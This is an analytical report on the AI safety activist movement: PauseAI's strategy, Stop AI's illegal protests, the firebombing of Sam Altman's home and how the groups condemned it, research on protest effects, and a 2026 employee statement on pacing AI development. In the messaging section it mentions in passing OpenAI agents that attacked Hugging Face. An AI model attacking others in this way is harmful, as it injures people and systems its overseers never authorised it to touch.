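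A critic of this view answered that researchers risk little by calling a pause the best solution while admitting that it isn't politically possible yet, and that dismissing the idea altogether makes milder proposals look more extreme. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that policy groups worry too much about being respectable. Alfour, who designed ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers directly, argues that most politicians have never heard the case about extinction, let alone rejected it. The support of more than 100 British lawmakers for ControlAI's campaign is good evidence that a blunt demand does not always put politicians off, but it is weaker evidence about protest because ControlAI does not hold demonstrations.

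Some people agree with PauseAI and object only to its being an activist group. *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism* calls its members "good, thoughtful people" and shares their goal, but wants them to change almost everything they do. It argues that the public increasingly associates activists with vandalism, blocked roads and lies, and that PauseAI looks like the groups that do these things even though it does none of them.

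A British PauseAI protester replied that the UK has a large march or demonstration most weeks, and that people who notice PauseAI usually think it naive rather than evil. He said evidence of general hostility to activists would seriously change his view of the group's effectiveness. The critic admitted the claim was "entirely vibes".

Status may matter too. One supporter of PauseAI US admitted feeling silly about supporting the group, because public protest seems lower-status than machine learning research and long policy reports. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. People rarely give embarrassment as a reason for refusing to endorse a group, so it could be more common than the replies suggest.

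In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo credits climate activists with getting money into renewable energy, but thinks alignment research is much harder to speed up because its progress is hard to measure, its target changes faster, and money is less of a bottleneck. He cautions that if the field mainly needs people who see the situation clearly, adopting a culture that rewards successful campaigning could do it more harm than good.

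### The inside game, and the case against a mass movement

For most of its history, the AI safety movement has played what Transformer calls an "inside game". Its members tried to influence decisions by taking jobs in companies, governments and think tanks. They had some success. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced transparency rules, Britain set up an institute that recruited well-known researchers to test models, and the European Union's AI Act included requirements that safety advocates had supported. But Trump rescinded the order, and by November 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

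In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would make matters worse. His main reason is that knowledge of which AI policies are useful soon goes out of date. A movement built around pausing at GPT-4's level, or limiting training to 10^25 operations, would have had an unworkable demand within a few years. Experts can switch to a better policy, but supporters who joined for the old one may feel betrayed.

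A movement for AI safety would also struggle to tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone agreed that fewer deaths meant success. Extinction risk has no similar measure. Leicht therefore expects supporters to drift towards causes they can see and understand, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of big technology companies. A politician could then satisfy them with a law that regulates AI but does nothing about superintelligence.

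He also worries about losing public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks this happened because politicians believed the opposition to the ban was genuine. If rich donors had set up the groups phoning politicians, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them as fake. He thinks PauseAI escaped this accusation only because it played a small part in the opposition.

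Finally, he thinks a protester's mistake would damage every AI safety organisation, since few people can tell them apart and some share funders. He would rather have separate groups for narrower interests, such as artists, workers or young people. He wants them to resemble Encode, a youth group that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

PauseAI's record supports part of this argument. In 2024 it proposed the GPT-4 benchmark and the 10^25 limit that Leicht considers unworkable. But it later dropped the benchmark, apparently without losing its members. A small group can probably change its demands more easily than a movement of millions, so this may not show whether PauseAI could do the same if it grew that large.

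Another argument against a movement is that it may win political support and then lose control of it. A commenter on PauseAI's plans gave the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The United States created it to restrain the railways, but the railways may have ended up using it against competitors. AI companies could similarly set up their own safety body, get it exempted from a treaty for "safety research", and carry on while everyone else had to stop. The commenter still supported campaigning for a global halt.

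PauseAI takes this possibility seriously. When one of its volunteers proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague from another country's chapter, who had worked on climate change, saw within minutes how companies could use them to look responsible. Experienced campaigners are valuable for this reason, but stopping such a tactic in a treaty negotiation is much harder than spotting it in a meeting.

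### PauseAI's case for a movement

PauseAI answered such doubts in mid-2026, while asking for donations. It described an imaginary meeting in which an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament (MEP). The expert convinces her, but she does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and none of her voters have mentioned the subject. A better briefing would not help. PauseAI says something like this happened at its own conference in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

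PauseAI thinks a pause needs public support, agreement among experts, several willing governments, a technical plan, and people ready to act when a crisis creates an opportunity. It leaves the experts and the technical plan mostly to others and works on the rest. Its protests are meant to show politicians how many people care, so protesters don't need to present the best argument.

To keep the movement from drifting, the group also requires national chapters to follow a common charter. Chapters may organise their own work, but PauseAI can stop a chapter that breaks the charter from using its name. PauseAI US is outside this system, so PauseAI cannot discipline it in the same way.

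A critic objected that American officials had recently banned Anthropic's Fable model without any popular movement demanding it. PauseAI conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that a president can reverse such a decision as quickly as a predecessor made it, whereas a change in public opinion is harder to undo. That seems right, although a bad law with strong public support would also be hard to undo.

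One potential donor liked the strategy but thought PauseAI was working in the wrong countries, since it has no chapters in the United States or China. An Australian volunteer answered that allies and trading partners can press both governments to negotiate. The donor guessed that a treaty was about three times as likely if the push came from American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. If the guess is roughly right, PauseAI depends heavily on an American campaign it does not control.

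Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, also thinks there should be one about AI. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, find that civic groups working on AI safety receive less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding. They describe these groups as few, mostly in richer countries, and divided between those focused on present harms and those focused on extinction. They think AI advocacy has relied too much on slow-moving experts, and that a movement could press companies and politicians to show the caution the public wants.

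Cathy Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement can include very different groups because they agree on one goal, slowing and reversing warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a shared goal. Her report and Leicht's essay both hold that a movement needs a stable goal, but Rogers thinks regular meetings might produce one and Leicht doesn't.

### How broad should the coalition be?

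PauseAI US describes itself as a "big tent". Felix De Simone, its organising director, says it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept the group's proposed solutions. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator, for example, can join without believing that AI will kill anyone.

The international PauseAI also wants a broad membership, but it tries to keep catastrophic risk at the centre and says it will not associate itself with general anti-AI feeling. But keeping that focus is difficult. An Australian director estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems. He says that when someone raises data centres, volunteers try to stick to the facts and return to extinction.

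In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people came, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The marchers included picture-book illustrators and a computing graduate worried about extinction, and one speaker hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all concluded that AI development should slow down.

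Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk that day, but one marcher who shared that concern was disappointed that a PauseAI speaker never mentioned it. The marcher also disputed PauseAI's later claim that people at the closing discussion had decided for themselves to support a pause. The organisers had chosen the demand for a pause before the march, and the marcher did not think anyone had changed their mind.

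Many at the march worried about the water that data centres use for cooling. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, gave this as an example of why a broad alliance would fail. He told Transformer that people with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation" would overwhelm the AI safety side. A data centre can strain a dry town's supply even if AI uses very little of a whole country's water, so a resident and a researcher may both be right. But a campaigner who gives a lawmaker a wildly wrong national figure will be less believable about superintelligence.

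Correcting allies can also alienate them. One effective altruist thinks that answering worries about data centres with "well, actually" does more harm than good, because it sounds like clever people calling everyone else stupid. They would still correct mistakes, but only after acknowledging that the companies face few rules and may care little about the towns where they build.

A campaign about water use could succeed without slowing AI development, even if its claims were accurate. If residents oppose a data centre and the company agrees to cool it with recycled water, the company can still train the same model as before. Copyright campaigns have a similar problem. A law that makes developers pay for artists' work might slow them down, but large companies can afford the licences, while independent safety researchers who rely on free data may not be able to.

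Some researchers therefore want to talk mainly about superintelligence. One argued that politicians will adopt policies drastic enough to help, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight advanced chips, only if they understand the danger. On this view, talking about AI's water use takes time away from explaining that danger, which is hard to do. The best reply, from a participant in another discussion, is that if the other members of a coalition are strong enough to take it over, the people worried about extinction were probably too weak to win alone.

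Tests of campaign messages favour a broader approach. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a Social Change Lab trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, in which extinction was the least mobilising message. These results are about getting people to act, and someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs may not stay to campaign for a treaty on superintelligence.

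Advocates may be able to begin with familiar problems and work up to the larger danger. In focus groups in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal Americans and recorded their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with both groups. It started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ended with possible catastrophe. But the story was an argument for safety guardrails, so its success does not show that either group would support a pause.

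Both PauseAI groups want to avoid becoming partisan. De Simone saw this happen to climate change in the United States and wants to prevent it "at all costs". A broad movement makes that harder, because people bring their other politics with them, and it is hard to organise people who must never mention their other opinions. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* asks leading figures in AI safety to stop commenting on housing, foreign policy and campus culture, because such comments make AI look like one more political cause. But *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a supporter of a broad movement who is alarmed by polarisation, insists that people should campaign honestly for what they believe.

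### Does peaceful protest help?

The closest historical comparison may be the campaign against genetically modified crops in Europe. In 2023, a researcher who disclosed having joined several AI protests studied that campaign to see whether protesters could bring about an American pause on AI. The study took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six expert historians.

Opposition to the crops grew between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed the crops from their products, and from 1999 the EU stopped approving new ones for several years. The researcher found no protest of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Small groups got attention with stunts, such as occupying the offices of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes.

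Circumstances also helped the protesters a great deal. Mad cow disease had frightened people about food, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made them uneasy about biotechnology. Green parties were in government in several countries, and each country could act without waiting for the others. Supermarkets could drop the ingredients at little cost to shoppers, whereas AI companies are hard to boycott because so many products use AI. The researcher concluded that AI protesters' lack of political allies outweighed the reasons for optimism. AI protesters have since gained some allies, including Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, but an international treaty still requires much more agreement than a national ban on a crop.

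A reader objected that scientists generally consider these crops safe, and the researcher agreed that Europe had regulated them too heavily. The case therefore supports PauseAI's belief that a few protesters can help change policy, but also its critics' fear that a movement can win with bad information.

The study also drew on a larger survey of 120 experts on protest. Of these, 67 per cent thought it at least quite important for protesters to have a sympathetic government, and 64 per cent said the same about public opinion. They also rated strategic, non-violent disruption highly, but the word "strategic" makes this hard to interpret, since few people would recommend badly planned disruption.

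Critics of activism often cite six experiments in which people read about protests and supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or damaged property. These experiments are a poor guide to PauseAI, which does not allow illegal protest. The study of modified crops identified a more relevant risk. AI campaigners have allies at the companies they protest against and could lose them, whereas the protesters against Monsanto had no friends inside the company. But a PauseAI volunteer says that several talented researchers he knows went into alignment because of the group.

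There is little direct evidence on whether AI protests work. In 2025 PauseAI's British chapter organised a letter to Demis Hassabis, which 60 policymakers signed, complaining that Google DeepMind had not given Britain's AI safety institute access to a model before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. The letter may have helped, but Google might have done this anyway.

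### A popular pause and an unpopular organisation

Polls suggest that many Americans like the idea of a pause. In April 2023 YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent supported it strongly or somewhat. By July support on the same question had fallen to 61 per cent. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used slightly different wording that April and found 51 per cent support. The pause in these polls is much weaker than the international halt with no fixed end that PauseAI demands, because a six-month pause on some AI could leave most companies untouched.

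The question matters even more in newer polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Because the poll combined safety with data security, someone could give that answer just to keep their medical records private.

None of these polls asked about PauseAI. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, noticed that people in its survey wanted to slow down or pause AI, yet FLI's statement on superintelligence drew far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because FLI had more money and famous allies. Still, researchers such as Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks have endorsed ControlAI's campaign for a worldwide prohibition, so a strict demand does not by itself keep researchers away.

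A group that acts on an idea will probably always be less popular than the idea itself. It has to choose its tactics, its allies and the exact terms of its demand, and it loses some people with each choice. If 60 per cent of researchers wanted a pause, and the group lost 30 per cent of its remaining supporters with each of these three choices, only about 21 per cent of researchers would support it.

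## What do the groups do when activists break the law or turn violent?

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI forbids illegal protest, even when it is peaceful. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI US later said it had never worked with Stop AI. According to Transformer, PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, the year he co-founded Stop AI. Both accounts can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI was founded.

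### Blocked doors and hunger strikes

In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena for the protesters' trial. Reichstadter went to the county jail in December for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

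In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, 69, reported to jail to serve 14 days after being convicted over a Stop AI protest in which she locked OpenAI's doors, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) also calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had been jailed earlier, so Kaufmyn was presumably the first to serve a sentence.

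Stop AI accepts arrests like these but says it is committed to nonviolence. PauseAI is stricter and rules out illegal action even when it is nonviolent.

Stop AI has also been hostile to people who share its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called one of the speakers, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah runs a global health charity and chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, and Stop AI has criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky online. One of its best-known supporters, Émile Torres, is a prominent critic of the whole AI safety field. Researchers who avoid Stop AI may therefore be reacting to its insults as much as to its blocking of doors.

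PauseAI's rule does not exclude hunger strikes, which are legal and harm only the striker, but many people would find them more extreme than blocking a door. In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi used a more drastic tactic than PauseAI does but made a milder demand. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other companies agreed to stop too.

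Neither Transformer nor Goldman names any organisation that endorsed the strikes. Because the strikers acted largely as individuals, groups could admire them without taking responsibility for them, or disapprove without saying so. Drastic tactics remained unusual a year later. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency about the danger and their openness to drastic measures.

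### The expulsion of Sam Kirchner

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled Kirchner, one of its founders. The group says he assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its money, and that he made statements renouncing nonviolence. The member, whom Goldman identifies as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept Kirchner away from the money and warned the police and the companies. City Journal reports that he then vanished from his apartment.

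On Friday 21 November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers warned the police about a man threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". Goldman reports that the callers named Kirchner. But soon after the lockdown, City Journal and Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* both said it was unclear whether he had made the threats. Shortly before the lockdown, Kirchner had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. No attack took place. He was still missing in July 2026, so no court had heard the allegation of assault or his answer to it.

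Stop AI published its disavowal on the day of the lockdown, but it had already reported its own co-founder to the police. Gamson argued that some expulsions are mainly messages to an audience. The police report is better evidence that the group meant what it said, because the group made it before anyone had been hurt and at some risk to its reputation.

Stop AI's public statements were more defensive. The group called Kirchner "one of our members", though he was a co-founder, and said he had betrayed its core values. The following April it said it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". There is no report that the group ever organised violence, but Kirchner had apparently wanted to abandon nonviolence.

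PauseAI US responded by distancing itself from all of Stop AI, not only from Kirchner, and emphasised its own commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law. Torres, who had supported Stop AI, condemned Kirchner's actions but not the group.

The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that published the 2023 extinction statement, had already taken a stricter position that year. It hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. Nobody accused Sherman of planning to burn down a lab, but the centre asks politicians and company leaders to sign its statements and would have found it hard to keep him as its public representative.

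### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The authorities say the firebomb set fire to an outside gate, and that less than an hour later the attacker reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

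San Francisco prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges. Prosecutors allege that he told security guards he wanted to kill everyone inside the headquarters and that he was carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives.

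He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press (2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and that the charges are excessive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The court also heard in July that his diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer was not asking for that at the time. No court had yet ruled on what he did or why.

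People sometimes count a second attack two days later, when police arrested two people near Altman's home for negligently firing a gun. OpenAI said the incident was unrelated and that there was no sign anyone was targeting the house.

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators considered one ambiguous and warned him about it. In December 2025, he posted: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says he had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events.

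Stop AI says he joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He got a firm yes and stopped posting there several months before the attack.

If these accounts are accurate, he found two groups that shared his fears, and neither encouraged him to be violent. But both accounts come from organisations with a strong interest in seeming uninvolved. PauseAI made itself more credible by admitting that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

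### How the groups condemned it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the attack the same day. Its CEO, Anthony Aguirre, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI had released a statement by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Yudkowsky published a long essay on 13 April, and Stop AI posted its account of the suspect on 14 April.

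The groups all rejected violence, but they emphasised different things. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and said it wanted Altman and his family to be safe. It also argued that frightened people look for a way to act, and that peaceful groups make violence less likely by giving them one. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters because it can "give people something other than violence to do".

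Elmore, speaking for PauseAI US, stressed democratic action and her group's distance from the suspect. She was on her way to Washington for a legal demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She pointed out that the suspect had used the international group's server rather than her own group's channels, and said people were smearing her by connecting her to the attack.

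At MIRI, Nate Soares and Yudkowsky argued mainly that violence would not work. "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones," Soares wrote. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that the danger doesn't depend on any one person, so AI development would go on without Altman. He thinks a law that applies to everyone everywhere, including Altman, could stop it. People would know in advance what the law forbids and could avoid punishment by obeying it. A vigilante offers no such assurance and cannot stop every company in every country.

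Yudkowsky also warned young readers about people online who taunted them for not being violent. Some supporters of faster AI had written that anyone who really believed AI could cause human extinction would bomb a data centre. He thought the taunts were evidence that violence would hurt the campaign, since people don't urge their opponents to do things that would help those opponents win.

Critics have long accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency because he condemns violence but wants governments to enforce a ban by force. MIRI's draft treaty would let governments bomb data centres as a last resort. He answers most of this charge by distinguishing predictable law from private violence, but a commenter under his essay thought he had not shown that the distinction always favours the state. Parliament, for example, fought Charles I because it thought the king was breaking the law, and some modern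 governments use force unpredictably. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky was only writing about countries with functioning police.

Another commenter agreed with the conclusion but doubted that it would persuade someone planning an attack. Yudkowsky had compared such an attack to committing an unrelated cruelty in the hope of curing a relative's cancer. The commenter pointed out that a would-be attacker sees Altman as one of the causes of the race, so the violence would not seem unrelated. A better comparison might be a man who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer.

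Arguing that violence doesn't work can sound cold, and some critics concluded that campaigners who make this argument would use violence if it did work. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that nearly everyone already agrees firebombing a house is immoral, so people spend their time on the less obvious point that violence doesn't work. PauseAI's moral language is still probably better for reassuring the public, while Yudkowsky aims his argument at readers who think saving the world might justify anything.

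Mowshowitz thought that most, but not all, people worried about extinction had behaved well. He called Reichstadter's statement on the attack "quite bad" and thought PauseAI's statement risked inflaming the situation by presenting the attack as a reason to build a bigger pause movement. He wanted campaigners to stop calling people at AI companies murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves, even if they believed it. He saw nothing wrong with "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because it predicts a result without calling anyone a killer. Much of what Stop AI's protesters have shouted at researchers would break these rules.

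### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made this case in the most detail, to Goldman. She argued that when well-known people keep insisting that everyone is about to die, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower does something extreme. She considered the November 2025 lockdown at OpenAI an earlier warning sign. She did not claim that PauseAI had called for violence, and said that Elmore never advocates it.

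Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology violently with groups that want regulation or a pause. He said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the peaceful groups, and he thought that ignoring them could make violence more likely. The Luddites, early nineteenth-century English textile workers, objected to how employers were introducing machines rather than to the machines themselves, and in his account they turned to violence after nobody listened.

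Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano could both be right. A frightening message might push a few unstable people to violence, while a peaceful group that repeats the message steers others away from violence. The important question is which effect is larger, and two cases are too few to answer it. Kirchner helped to run a campaign group and Moreno-Gama had joined two online forums, but these ties don't prove that the groups influenced them. People who are already terrified of AI naturally seek out others who share the fear, so we would expect a violent person with that fear to have visited a PauseAI forum even if PauseAI had no influence on him. Mowshowitz makes this point about Moreno-Gama, and the claim of psychosis makes the cause even less certain.

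A few days after the attack, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence. Threats against public figures have become more prominent across American politics for reasons unrelated to AI. Mowshowitz was most alarmed by Instagram comments in which members of the public with no apparent interest in extinction risk cheered the attack.

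Like campaigners, some AI company leaders have warned about extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015 and signed the extinction statement in 2023. If such language encourages violence, he and other company leaders have contributed too. Weiss-Blatt's argument could be extended to them, but few of the people who used it against PauseAI did so.

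People may be right to give warnings even if doing so makes violence slightly more likely. Doctors do not stop reporting the dangers of a drug because one patient might attack the manufacturer. Yudkowsky thinks leaders have a duty to ask their followers to be peaceful, but he argues that a few mentally ill people should not decide what everyone else may discuss. This defence is strongest when the warning is accurate and calm, and it hardly justifies calling a named person a mass murderer.

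### What radicals do for moderates

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that violence hurts the campaign to stop superintelligence. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed research on protest mostly agreed. He was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones do not, but he gave only a 40 per cent chance that violent protests backfire. A critic replied that few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violence works, and that surveys of a violent group's popularity don't measure what it gains by frightening people.

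Most of that research is about whether a tactic helps the people who use it. Sociologists have also studied how a radical flank affects the moderate groups in the same movement. Radicals might make moderates look more reasonable by comparison, which is called a positive radical flank effect, or discredit the whole movement, which is called a negative one.

In 1984, the sociologist Herbert Haines published a study of the income that seven American civil rights organisations received from outside supporters between 1957 and 1970. As some activists became more radical and riots broke out in cities, moderate groups such as the National Urban League received several times as much money. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had embraced Black Power, lost much of its support. Haines concluded that white donors were funding moderates partly because the radicals alarmed them. But he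 could not observe how much moderates would have received without the riots, and the peaceful campaigns and new civil rights laws of those years may also have attracted money.

Experiments can deal with this problem. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants in each experiment read the same description of a moderate group, but different descriptions of another group in the same movement. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only made radical demands. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more. But participants only read short descriptions of activists, and people directly affected by a protest, such as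 drivers stuck on a motorway, may react differently.

A 2024 study of real protests came to a similar conclusion. In November 2022 supporters of Just Stop Oil spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues used surveys of 1,415 British adults from before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which suggests that the protests contributed to the rise. But a UN climate summit was taking place at the same time, and people who noticed the protests may also have noticed other climate news. The rise was also small, though three percentage points would be more than a million adults if it held across the country.

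If AI protests work the same way, Stop AI may make PauseAI look moderate by blocking doors, and PauseAI's marches may do the same for ControlAI or for a researcher who wants a conditional pause. The distinction between tactics and demands suggests that MIRI does not help the moderates much just by asking for a stricter treaty. Trazzi's hunger strike, a drastic tactic with a mild demand, might help them more.

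The results may not apply to AI, because people can only prefer the moderate group if they can tell it from the radical one. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas few people know the difference between PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI. The disavowals may help, since the public learns from each one that there are two groups.

The studies also measured donations and public sympathy, not researchers' opinions. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who had to shelter in place because of a threat may not think more kindly of PauseAI, even though its members are less frightening.

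None of this research shows that attacking someone's home would help anybody. The Just Stop Oil study was about blocked roads, and the experiments used written descriptions. Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that moderates would benefit from violence for long. He thinks society is right to punish a movement that seems to benefit from violence, even when its leaders condemn the violence, because leaders could otherwise send assassins and deny any connection. If PauseAI visibly gained from attacks on AI executives, people would have good reason to trust it less the next time it disavowed an attack.

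## Why did company staff who would not back a ban support pacing?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a statement about controlling the speed of AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed it, though no head of a frontier company had signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. By December he had delayed training Anthropic's next model and asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but he still opposed a pause.

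### The request for tools

Anthropic had made a similar case in June, when it published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that can then do the same. It called for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, but did not offer to stop by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

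The employees' short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. The signatories thought that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, including both technology and forms of governance.

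They did not define these tools. In a comment published with the statement, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he wanted to start by making companies disclose more about how they train models and use them internally. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wanted rigorous measurements of risk that other countries could verify. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but warned that people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI meant.

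### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an archive on the code-sharing site GitHub, listed 1,134 signatories on the day of the launch, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The rest worked at smaller or less involved companies, such as Thinking Machines and Microsoft. By the next day, the total had reached 1,224.

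On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The last row is the least reliable. Some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower. The staff numbers also include salespeople and recruiters, so they don't show what share of researchers signed. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known names had signed. The only big absence he noticed was Elon Musk's AI company, which had become part of SpaceX.

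Many of the researchers on the list had publicly disagreed with each other about a ban. Leo Gao of OpenAI had signed the 2025 statement, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had thought a ban politically unachievable. Dean Ball, who had attacked the 2025 statement as unworkable and had since joined OpenAI, was also on the list. FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna signed as a DeepMind researcher, and Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

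Nanda said in 2025 that he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees were willing to call for a shutdown. The 1,134 signatories of the July statement asked for much less than a shutdown, so the statement does not prove him wrong.

### A slowdown now, or an option for later?

Seventy signatories left public comments, which are the best evidence of what they thought they were supporting. About eight wanted AI development slowed now or very soon. Gao wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

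About 18 commenters wanted the option to pace AI development later. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace was dangerous yet. Song called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" and thought the world might never need it. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed attempt could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan made in advance to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted a much stronger option and thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

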